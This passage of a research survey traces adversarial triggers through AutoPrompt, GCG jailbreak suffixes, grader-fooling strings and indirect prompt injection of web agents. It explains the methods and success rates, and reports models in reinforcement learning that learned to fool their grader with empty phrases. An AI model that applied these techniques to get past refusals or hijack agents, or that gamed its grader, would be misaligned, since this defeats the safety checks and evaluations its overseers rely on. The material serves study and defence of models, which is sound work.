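One decoy was often enough against an attacker who used the standard search, but not against an attacker who skipped the 20 best candidates at each step to avoid suspiciously effective words. The table shows the share of attacked SST reviews that DARCY detected.

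| Model | Standard search, one decoy | Standard search, five decoys | Modified search, one decoy | Modified search, five decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 99.9% | 100.0% | 39.6% | 89.4% |
| Convolutional network | 96.7% | 99.3% | 19.6% | 71.5% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 89.4% |

Le and colleagues also tried a simpler defence: developers attack their own model several times and train a detector on the triggers they find. This worked about as well as DARCY against the standard search on most datasets, but missed many attacks on SST. The researchers suggested that SST has more dataset artifacts, and so more triggers than a few searches will find.

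DARCY also depends on keeping its second network secret. Detection fell sharply when the attacker had access to that network and could search for triggers it would miss. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced triggers that are harder to tell apart from normal text. These triggers reduced DARCY's detection rate by at least 40.8% on recurrent networks and 90.6% on convolutional ones.

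### Training models to resist triggers

Adversarial training adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. Arockiaraj and colleagues trained a sentiment model this way for 100 rounds, searching after each round for new triggers to use in the next. Accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, which is still less than half. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%, so the model did not become resistant just by ignoring emotional words.

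Repeating the search this often is practical only when each search takes little computation. The 100 rounds took about two hours on the small sentiment model. For chat models, finding a single suffix can take hours even with several graphics cards, and the attack that Jain and colleagues studied ran the models 513,000 times.

They therefore trained a language model to refuse harmful requests that people had written, with no suffixes found by search. Requests with suffixes still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. This was a weak test of adversarial training because the model had barely learned to refuse. Even without a suffix, harmful requests still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time.

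## 2020 to 2023: From AutoPrompt to suffixes against chat models

The trigger search lowers the loss on whatever output its user chooses. An attacker chooses a wrong answer, but the same search can look for words that help a model answer correctly. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it this way a year after the first triggers. Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh worked on both *AUTOPROMPT* and the 2019 paper.

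### Triggers that help a model

Shin and colleagues wanted to know what masked language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn from general text. These models learn by filling in blanks in sentences. Developers usually adapt them to a task by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. If a fine-tuned model judges film reviews well, it is hard to tell whether it could already do so before fine-tuning. The researchers therefore left the weights unchanged and turned each task into a sentence with a blank for the model to fill.

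In the sentiment task, the prompt consists of the review, a few trigger tokens that are the same for every review, and the blank, in that order. The best prompt for RoBERTa used the tokens "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". AutoPrompt scores each label by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to a few words linked to it, such as "marvelous" for positive and "worse" for negative.

The triggers start as blanks, and each step of the search tries to improve one of them. It selects the k most promising replacements from the vocabulary V:

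V_cand = top-k over w ∈ V of [ w_inᵀ ∇ log p(y | x_prompt) ]

Here w_in is the embedding of the candidate token w, and p(y | x_prompt) is the probability the model gives the correct label y after the full prompt. The gradient is with respect to the embedding of the current trigger token. The search then runs the model with each candidate on a separate batch of examples and keeps the best candidate.

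AutoPrompt ranks tokens by the 2019 formula, except that the target is the right label instead of a wrong one. Wallace and colleagues ranked tokens by (e′ − e_adv,i)ᵀ ∇L, lowest first, and dropping the current embedding e_adv,i doesn't change the ranking. For a classifier, L is −log p of the target label, so the tokens with the lowest e′ᵀ ∇L are those with the highest e′ᵀ ∇ log p, which is AutoPrompt's score.

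The table shows accuracy on SST. The hand-written prompt was "this movie was" followed by the blank, with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the label words.

| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

The trigger tokens may not account for all of the improvement, because AutoPrompt could use several words for each label, while the hand-written prompt had one. Going from one label word to three raised AutoPrompt's accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, whereas changing the number of trigger tokens made little difference.

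AutoPrompt also chose its own label words for natural language inference. For contradiction, one set included "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor", although the examples came from SICK rather than SNLI. On a version of SICK with equal numbers of all three labels, RoBERTa reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Its contradiction answers were right 84.9% of the time and its neutral answers 57.3%. On a paraphrase dataset and another entailment dataset, neither hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt's did much better than chance.

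### Recalling facts or guessing them

Shin and colleagues then tested factual recall with LAMA, a set of facts for a model to complete, such as a person's place of birth. They searched for one prompt for each of 41 relations, using up to 1,000 other facts of the same kind. They barred proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data, so that a prompt could not contain common answers.

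BERT's top prediction was correct for 43.3% of the facts with AutoPrompt, 34.1% with the best single prompts from earlier work and 31.1% with hand-written ones. AutoPrompt did especially well where a relation is awkward to put into words. Its prompt for an athlete's playing position was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but full of sports terms. It could do worse than hand-written prompts where the wording is easy. For capital cities, BERT was right 73.9% of the time with the hand-written prompt and 40.2% with AutoPrompt's.

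The researchers concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested. They treated the score as a lower bound on that knowledge because the search adds no weights to the model.

But a prompt can carry information from the examples used to find it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed how much of LAMA someone could guess from AutoPrompt's training facts without any language model. Always giving the most common answer for each relation was right 17.3% of the time, and a simple classifier that also looked at the words in the subject's name was right 24.6%. The classifier learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

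They then replaced BERT's embeddings with random numbers, which removed what the model had learned about individual words. AutoPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers. The search must have picked up patterns in the training facts, because the model could hardly have recalled those answers.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, approached the question by blanking out the subject, so that the model saw only the prompt. They measured how far its answers then were from the mix of correct answers in LAMA, using the KL divergence, which is smaller for more similar distributions. On the large version of BERT, the prompts that came closest to this mix also scored best:

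| Prompts | Correct answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.36% | 12.27 |
| Mined from text | 39.49% | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.36% | 10.27 |

When the task was to name where a person worked, the mined prompt "was born in" produced the right answer 40.3% of the time, compared with only 11.0% for "used to work in". The birthplace prompt did better because it made the model name places that were common answers in the dataset.

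The same kind of search had found "nobody" in SNLI for a similar reason. It selects tokens that change the loss, whether the change comes from knowledge or from a dataset artifact. *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of this research, still described it as unclear whether better scores came from the model's knowledge or from the prompts. This doubt applies to what AutoPrompt reveals about a model, not to whether the search can control the model's answers.

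Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PromptAttack*, turned AutoPrompt's method back into an attack by choosing the tokens with the lowest scores for the correct label. RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews was 89.8% with a helpful AutoPrompt template and 33.0% with a harmful one. BERT's fell from 82.3% to 44.6%. The test had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. BERT's result could mean that the review had little effect on its predictions, but RoBERTa's is so far below 50% that the template must have pushed it toward the wrong label.

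### Other ways to search for tokens

Three later methods tried to improve on the estimate from a single gradient. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA, which searches for probabilities instead of tokens. For each position in a text, it keeps a list of probabilities π over the whole vocabulary and gives the model a weighted average of all the embeddings:

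e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust all positions at once. A technique called the Gumbel-softmax adds random noise that makes the average behave more like a single sampled token. After the search, the attacker samples real tokens from the probabilities until a resulting text fools the model. GBDA also penalises text that is unlikely or differs in meaning from the original. It cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, but with a separate attack for each article.

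*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method for finding useful prompts, such as a short text that makes an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture. PEZ moves embeddings and finds the nearest tokens, as Behjati and colleagues had done in 2019, but it keeps the embeddings' exact positions from one step to the next, rather than those of the tokens.

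In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, the current embedding is (0, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). With a step size of 0.2, the first step leads to (−0.1, 0.2), where the nearest token is still the current one. A method that returns to that token after every step would repeat this move forever. PEZ computes each gradient at the nearest real token but applies it to the remembered position, so it continues to (−0.2, 0.4) and then (−0.3, 0.6), where the nearest token is B, at (0, 1).

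*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA, which is closer to AutoPrompt in that it also ranks the vocabulary by gradient and tests the best candidates. To make the ranking more accurate, ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens in the same position, instead of using only the gradient at the current token.

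Jones and colleagues compared the methods by using each to search for prompts that make GPT-2 write a given three-token toxic phrase. They counted only phrases for which at least one run of any method had succeeded, since some phrases may be impossible to produce. ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%.

ARCA can also search for the prompt and output together, which is useful when a developer wants to find any harmless-looking prompt that leads to toxic text. AutoPrompt never succeeded at this in the ARCA paper's tests. For a token in the output, AutoPrompt's gradient reflects only how that token affects later tokens, not how likely the model is to generate it. ARCA calculates that likelihood exactly.

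### Why failed attacks did not show that chat models were safe

Developers train chat models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether searching for adversarial text could overcome this training. They used GBDA and ARCA, which they chose as the strongest descendant of HotFlip and the 2019 triggers.

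The researchers attacked three models: GPT-2; a version of Meta's LLaMA that could chat but had no safety training; and Vicuna, a LLaMA-based chat model trained to avoid harmful replies. They changed up to thirty tokens in a user's message that followed a harmless conversation, trying to make the model write a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Chat software adds a marker that opens the model's turn, so the attacker no longer controls the last tokens before the reply. The table shows success rates with the added tokens before or after the user's question.

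| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna's low rates could mean that its training protected it, or that the searches were too weak to find working strings. Carlini and colleagues built tests with a known solution to distinguish between these possibilities.

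The researchers placed many short strings in front of a piece of text and recorded which token GPT-2 wrote next. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but it is likely to follow "The first name [Barack" with a closing bracket. They chose outputs that appeared about once in a million tries, then used ARCA and GBDA to search for any string that produced them. Every test had a known solution, so a perfect search would have solved them all.

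ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. If these searches usually miss a string that exists, their failure on Vicuna is weak evidence that no such string exists there. Carlini and colleagues ran the tests only on GPT-2, but they had found it the easiest of the three models to attack.

The tests do not prove that strings capable of defeating Vicuna exist, so the researchers turned to chat models that accept images, some of them built on Vicuna. They used gradients to adjust an image's pixels and made these models produce the chosen toxic text in every attempt. This shows that some inputs overcome the training, but it does not settle the question for text, because an image can give the model vectors that match no token. The researchers therefore offered only a conjecture that a better text search would succeed.

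### What GCG kept and changed

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented such a search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It looks for suffixes that make a chat model comply. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers.

Most of GCG's techniques had been used before. It ranks replacement tokens with the HotFlip estimate, runs the model on a selection of them, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. To make the suffix universal, it combines gradients and losses over many requests, as the 2019 search had done over a batch of texts. It can also combine several models, as Wallace and colleagues had done with two versions of BiDAF. In a talk later that year, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), one of GCG's developers, called its use of token gradients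 "not a new thing" and credited HotFlip and AutoPrompt.

The 2019 triggers for GPT-2 were optimized to produce a kind of content, whereas GCG suffixes are optimized to produce the opening of a compliant answer. The attacker doesn't have to specify the harmful content, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Carlini and colleagues had relied on the same tendency when they targeted only the first few tokens of a toxic reply.

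The opening restates the request, so it varies between requests while the suffix stays the same. Zou and colleagues included the restatement because a suffix that only had to produce agreement could succeed by changing the subject, for example to a request for a joke.

GCG also changed how the search chooses where to make a replacement. AutoPrompt picks one position per step and tests replacements only there, so the step achieves little if that position already holds a good token. GCG collects promising replacements for every position, tests a random selection of them, and keeps the best one. Both methods run the model equally often per step. HotFlip had also compared every position, but it relied on the estimate alone.

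| Method | Aim | Inputs covered | Positions considered per step | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (2017) | Any wrong label | One text | All, by estimate only | News and sentiment classifiers |
| Triggers (2019) | A chosen label, answer or kind of content | All texts of a kind | One at a time, from left to right | Classifiers, question-answering models, GPT-2 |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | The correct answer | All examples of a task or relation | One | BERT, RoBERTa |
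| GCG (2023) | The opening of a compliant answer | One or many harmful requests | All, with tests of a selection | Vicuna, Llama 2 |

### How much each change helped

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with the earlier methods on the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open chat models, Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2. In one test, the model had to write a particular harmful text word for word. In another, they searched for one suffix using 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones, counting any real attempt to comply as a success.

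| Method | Exact text, Vicuna | Exact text, Llama 2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

The paper's best-known comparison, a success rate of 88% for GCG and 25% for AutoPrompt, comes from the test that required Vicuna to output an exact text. The texts averaged 16 tokens, and a single different token counted as a failure. Both methods had the same target and the same number of tests, so GCG's advantage came mainly from considering every position in the suffix.

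On new requests, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG against Vicuna, so a search step from 2020 was enough to defeat this model once it was given the new target and applied to many requests at once. A month earlier, ARCA had succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, although it had done better than AutoPrompt on GPT-2. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that the target mattered a great deal. It is probably easier to get a model to start answering a question than to insert an unrelated insult into a harmless conversation.

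Llama 2 was harder to attack, and the choice of positions made a large difference on it. GCG had a success rate of 84%, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. Searching over many requests also seems to have made the suffix stronger, since GCG succeeded on only 56% of requests to Llama 2 when Zou and colleagues used it to make a separate suffix for each request.

GBDA and PEZ failed almost completely, even with the new target. Both adjust continuous numbers and convert them into tokens, which had already caused trouble for Cheng and colleagues and for He and Glass in 2018. But this approach can't fully explain PEZ's failure, because PEZ returns to real tokens at every step.

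Some of GCG's suffixes also worked on commercial chat models whose weights the researchers did not have.

Because GCG changed so little, Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had published such an attack before. They suggested that earlier research had concentrated on classifiers, where an attack has to leave the correct label unchanged and adding a string of nonsense proves little. This problem doesn't arise with harmful requests, because a chat model should refuse them whatever text is added. Suitable models were also new. Vicuna, whose weights anyone could download, came out in March 2023, four months before GCG.

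## 2023 to 2026: How chat-model suffixes differ from the earlier triggers

GCG searches for suffixes in much the same way that Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers, and most strings of either kind look like nonsense. But suffixes serve a different purpose, a different person usually adds them, and researchers need a different test to tell whether a suffix worked.

### Undoing a refusal

A sentiment trigger changes a classifier's label, and the GPT-2 triggers changed what the model wrote about, but neither had to overcome a refusal. A chat-model suffix only has to stop the model from refusing, because the user's request already specifies the content. One suffix can therefore work for requests on very different subjects, while Heidenreich and Williams needed new triggers for each topic.

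The effect of a suffix is also easier to measure. Zou and colleagues first sent 388 harmful requests to commercial chat models without a suffix. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Claude and PaLM 2 refused all of them. GPT-2, by contrast, sometimes wrote toxic text after ordinary prompts, and nobody measured how often it wrote racist text without the 2019 trigger.

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the reply begin with agreement, so the suffix might only produce those first words. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested this by inserting the agreeing words at the start of the reply. Many GCG suffixes still produced more harmful answers than a row of punctuation marks in the same place. With other suffixes, the model refused even after the reply began with agreement.

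Some suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues found one containing something like an instruction to begin with a word of agreement. Chat models follow instructions, so a suffix may work partly as an instruction, which isn't possible with a sentiment classifier.

### The user as attacker

In the 2019 scenarios, the attacker tampers with text that someone else will give to a model, such as a web page or a news article. With chat-model suffixes, the attacker is normally the user, who writes the request, adds the suffix and reads the answer.

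This gives the attacker more freedom. Someone who edits a web page has to prepare for questions nobody has asked yet. A user already knows the request, can try several suffixes, and can reword the request if they all fail. One member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. Users also don't need to hide the string from a human reader, though it may have to get past an automatic filter.

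A user with access to the model's weights doesn't need a universal suffix, because they can search for one that works on a single request. A universal suffix saves them from repeating the search for each request, and other people can copy it, as they could the earlier triggers. Users of commercial models usually have no access to the weights, so they depend on suffixes that transfer from other models.

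### Judging success

Researchers can score an attack on a classifier by comparing the model's answers with the dataset's labels. This is simple, but the score is misleading if the trigger changes the correct label, as negation words can in fact-checking.

Suffixes avoid this problem, but someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful. A common shortcut is to count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it is harmless. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, considered this method too brittle. They instead used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless, and subtracted each model's rate of harmful replies without a suffix from its rate with one.

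Model judges can be wrong too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested 150 small models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Based on the judge's labels, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average, but the researchers lowered that estimate to 27.8% after auditing the labels.

People don't always agree either. When two members of Chang's team separately labeled 1,200 replies, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other judges have done much better, such as the one Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used in a 2025 study of suffixes, which agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

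### What suffixes change inside a model

Dataset artifacts explain many of the early triggers, and researchers could find those artifacts by counting words. Researchers trying to explain chat-model suffixes have mostly examined the models' internal calculations.

Ben-Tov and colleagues focused on the template tokens that chat software places between the user's text and the reply. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google. They made each suffix for a single harmful request, but most worked on more than 2% of the 741 test requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

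The researchers then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix, which made nearly all the attacks fail. Blocking other parts of the text, such as the first words of the reply, from attending to the suffix had this effect only occasionally. They also took 300 failed attacks and replaced the attention output at the template tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request, which made most of them succeed.

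To measure how strongly a suffix controls the last template token, they split that token's attention output, Y, into the contributions of all the tokens it draws on. The suffix's dominance score is

D = ⟨Y_suffix, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

where Y_suffix is the total contribution of the suffix's tokens. The scores for all parts of the text add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Y is (4, 2) and the suffix contributes (3, 1). Its score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 14/20, or 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for everything else, including the request.

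GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including jailbreaks written by people, and the harmful request contributed very little. Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, so dominance only partly explains why some suffixes work on more requests than others.

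Experiments that changed the attention directly provide stronger evidence. In attacks that had succeeded about 60% of the time, Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two percentage points at most. A search that rewarded attention to the suffix also produced more universal suffixes, which worked on an average of 20.9% of requests on Gemma 2 instead of 11.2%.

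Subhash and colleagues had looked for a similar effect of triggers on attention in DistilBERT, but their results were inconclusive. It is therefore unclear whether triggers and suffixes work the same way. Most of the detailed evidence on suffixes comes from one small model.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied how suffixes affect a model's refusal direction. To find this direction, v, researchers average the model's internal activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. Ball and colleagues defined a suffix's push away from refusal as

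push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a_s, v⟩

where a is the activation for the request alone and a_s is the activation with the suffix added. If v is (1, 0), a is (3, 1) and a_s is (1, 2), the push is 3 − 1 = 2. The suffix has also moved the activation by 1 at a right angle to v, which the researchers measured separately.

They made 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on all four models. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less, accounting for under 5% of the variation in success.

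But although the push predicts success, increasing it does little to make a suffix succeed. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to reward a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose only from 1.4% to 2.1%, and stronger rewards lowered the rate. A weak refusal signal may be little more than a sign that the model is about to comply.

The two studies' findings are consistent, because a suffix that crowds out the request's contribution to the template tokens would let less information about the request's harmfulness reach the point where the reply begins. Neither study explains why a particular string has this effect, whereas the habits of SNLI's crowdworkers explain why "nobody" worked as a trigger.

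### Transfer to other chat models

Zou and colleagues made suffixes using the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial models. In their paper's introduction, they report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results depend heavily on the model and the number of suffixes the attacker may try.

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
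|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best single suffix made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Single suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Four suffixes in turn, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 rates are somewhat generous, because the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. They suspected that the attack worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. They also found that a long search could reduce transfer even while the loss on the source models kept falling. The question-answering triggers of 2019 had a similar problem, since removing some tokens made them work better on another model.

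Meade and colleagues repeated the search with the same source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. The suffixes transferred inconsistently, and hardly at all to models that had learned to refuse through preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling, they did not raise the rate of harmful replies, even for the requests used in the search. Suffixes made on preference-trained models did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The racist trigger of 2019 had worked almost equally well on two sizes of GPT-2, but GPT-2 had no refusal training.

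Some suffixes failed even on the model they were made for. Those made for Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, so unsuccessful searches may explain part of the poor transfer. Meade and colleagues claimed that GCG does not reliably find transferable triggers for preference-trained models, but stressed that they were not claiming such triggers cannot exist. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

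Transfer can also be uneven. Ball and colleagues later found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was hard to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

### Shared representations and shared data

Suffixes may transfer between some models because those models represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. For each model, they linked each of 10,000 harmless prompts to the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. They measured the similarity of two models by dividing the number of links the models shared by the number that appeared in either. If each model had 100 links and they shared 50, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

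They then tried 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests, collecting ten replies to each prompt. Success on one model predicted success on the other whenever the two models were very similar, but jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained one model on another's answers to harmless questions. In one of three such experiments, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the retrained model became more successful on the model it had imitated. GCG suffixes also became more successful. Wallace, Stern and Song had found the same advantage in 2020 when they attacked translation services through copies. This advantage supports Zou and colleagues' explanation for the high success rate on GPT-3.5.

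Models trained on similar data are not necessarily vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues started with 75 models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 datasets. They made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 final models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and compared the pattern of failures across prompts between pairs of models.

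| What the two models shared | Correlation | Share of pairs with the same best jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 27% |
| Neither the run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 | Not given |

A new run on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as a new run on different data. Two reruns with the same data and random seed as an earlier run still had correlations of only about 0.84 with it. The data did affect how often models failed to refuse overall, accounting for 49% of the differences between them.

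Shared training data was the main explanation for transfer between SNLI models. Chang's results suggest that data plays a smaller part in determining which jailbreaks transfer. The correlation between models with different pretraining data was still high, at 0.779, but the models had only about a billion parameters. The prompts were also public jailbreaks, many written by people, so suffixes found by search may behave differently.

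### Fixed strings that fool model graders

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, partly because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. A grader that outputs "yes" for correct and "no" for incorrect is a classifier, and a fixed string can make it misclassify answers, much as a trigger makes a sentiment model misclassify text.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that announce a solution, because the grader accepted them. The researchers then tested ten fixed responses, including such phrases and single punctuation marks, on many graders. The graders also saw the question and the correct answer. The table shows how often the graders accepted these empty responses to questions from a range of subjects.

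| Grader | Average of ten responses | Most effective response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Zhao and colleagues described the weakness as widespread, but it was rare in o1 and Claude 4 on these questions. On a second dataset, one phrase fooled o1 in 10.8% of cases. The researchers reduced the weakness by adding 20,000 empty opening sentences, labeled as wrong answers, to a grader's training data. The resulting graders accepted the ten test responses at most 0.2% of the time on the first set of questions, even though none of those responses had been in the added data.

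Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for such strings automatically, without using gradients. Their method collects short continuations to which the grader assigns high probability, then checks which ones change its decision from "no" to "yes". They tested six general-purpose models as graders on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 model-dataset pairs, more than 90% of the test cases had at least one string that made the grader wrongly answer "yes".

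This figure overstates the risk from any one string, because a pool could contain hundreds of them. The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%. The strings also replaced the whole answer, whereas a trigger is added to existing text. When Li and colleagues added their strings to real wrong answers, the average success rate was 27.5% on Llama 3.2 3B, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma graders, and 58.1% on Omni-Judge, a model made specifically for grading.

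A model can learn to fool a grader during training, without an attacker. In Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, five of ten training runs on one mathematics dataset and three of ten on another collapsed into answers that the grader wrongly accepted. After the researchers trained the grader to reject the strings they had found, none of the runs collapsed.

### Universal strings in web pages

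Researchers have also returned to the third-party attacker of 2019. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, put universal strings into web pages to control agents, programs that use a language model to operate a browser for someone. The agent reads the page's text along with the user's instructions, so anyone who controls part of the page can add text to the model's input, and a human visitor may never see that text.

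The researchers used GCG with a browser command as the target instead of agreement to a harmful request. Wallace and colleagues had ruled out a single fixed output for GPT-2, but a fixed output is possible again for an agent because it has to choose from a limited set of commands.

Johnson and colleagues attacked an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of five real websites, they searched for a string using 25 user goals and tested it on 200 others. The agent carried out the attacker's command, such as clicking an advertisement, at least 83% of the time on every site. Most of the failed attacks they described involved simple instructions with one obvious action, or replies in which the model began by explaining its reasoning.

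A string that had to work across websites was less reliable. Using copies of eight login pages, the researchers searched for a string that would make the agent send the user's login details to an attacker. On eleven new pages, the agent revealed the username or password on six, including both on three.

The strings made for the five websites failed on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Johnson and colleagues expected that searching on several models at once could improve transfer, but did not test this. With these strings, an attacker would need to know which model a visitor's agent was using.
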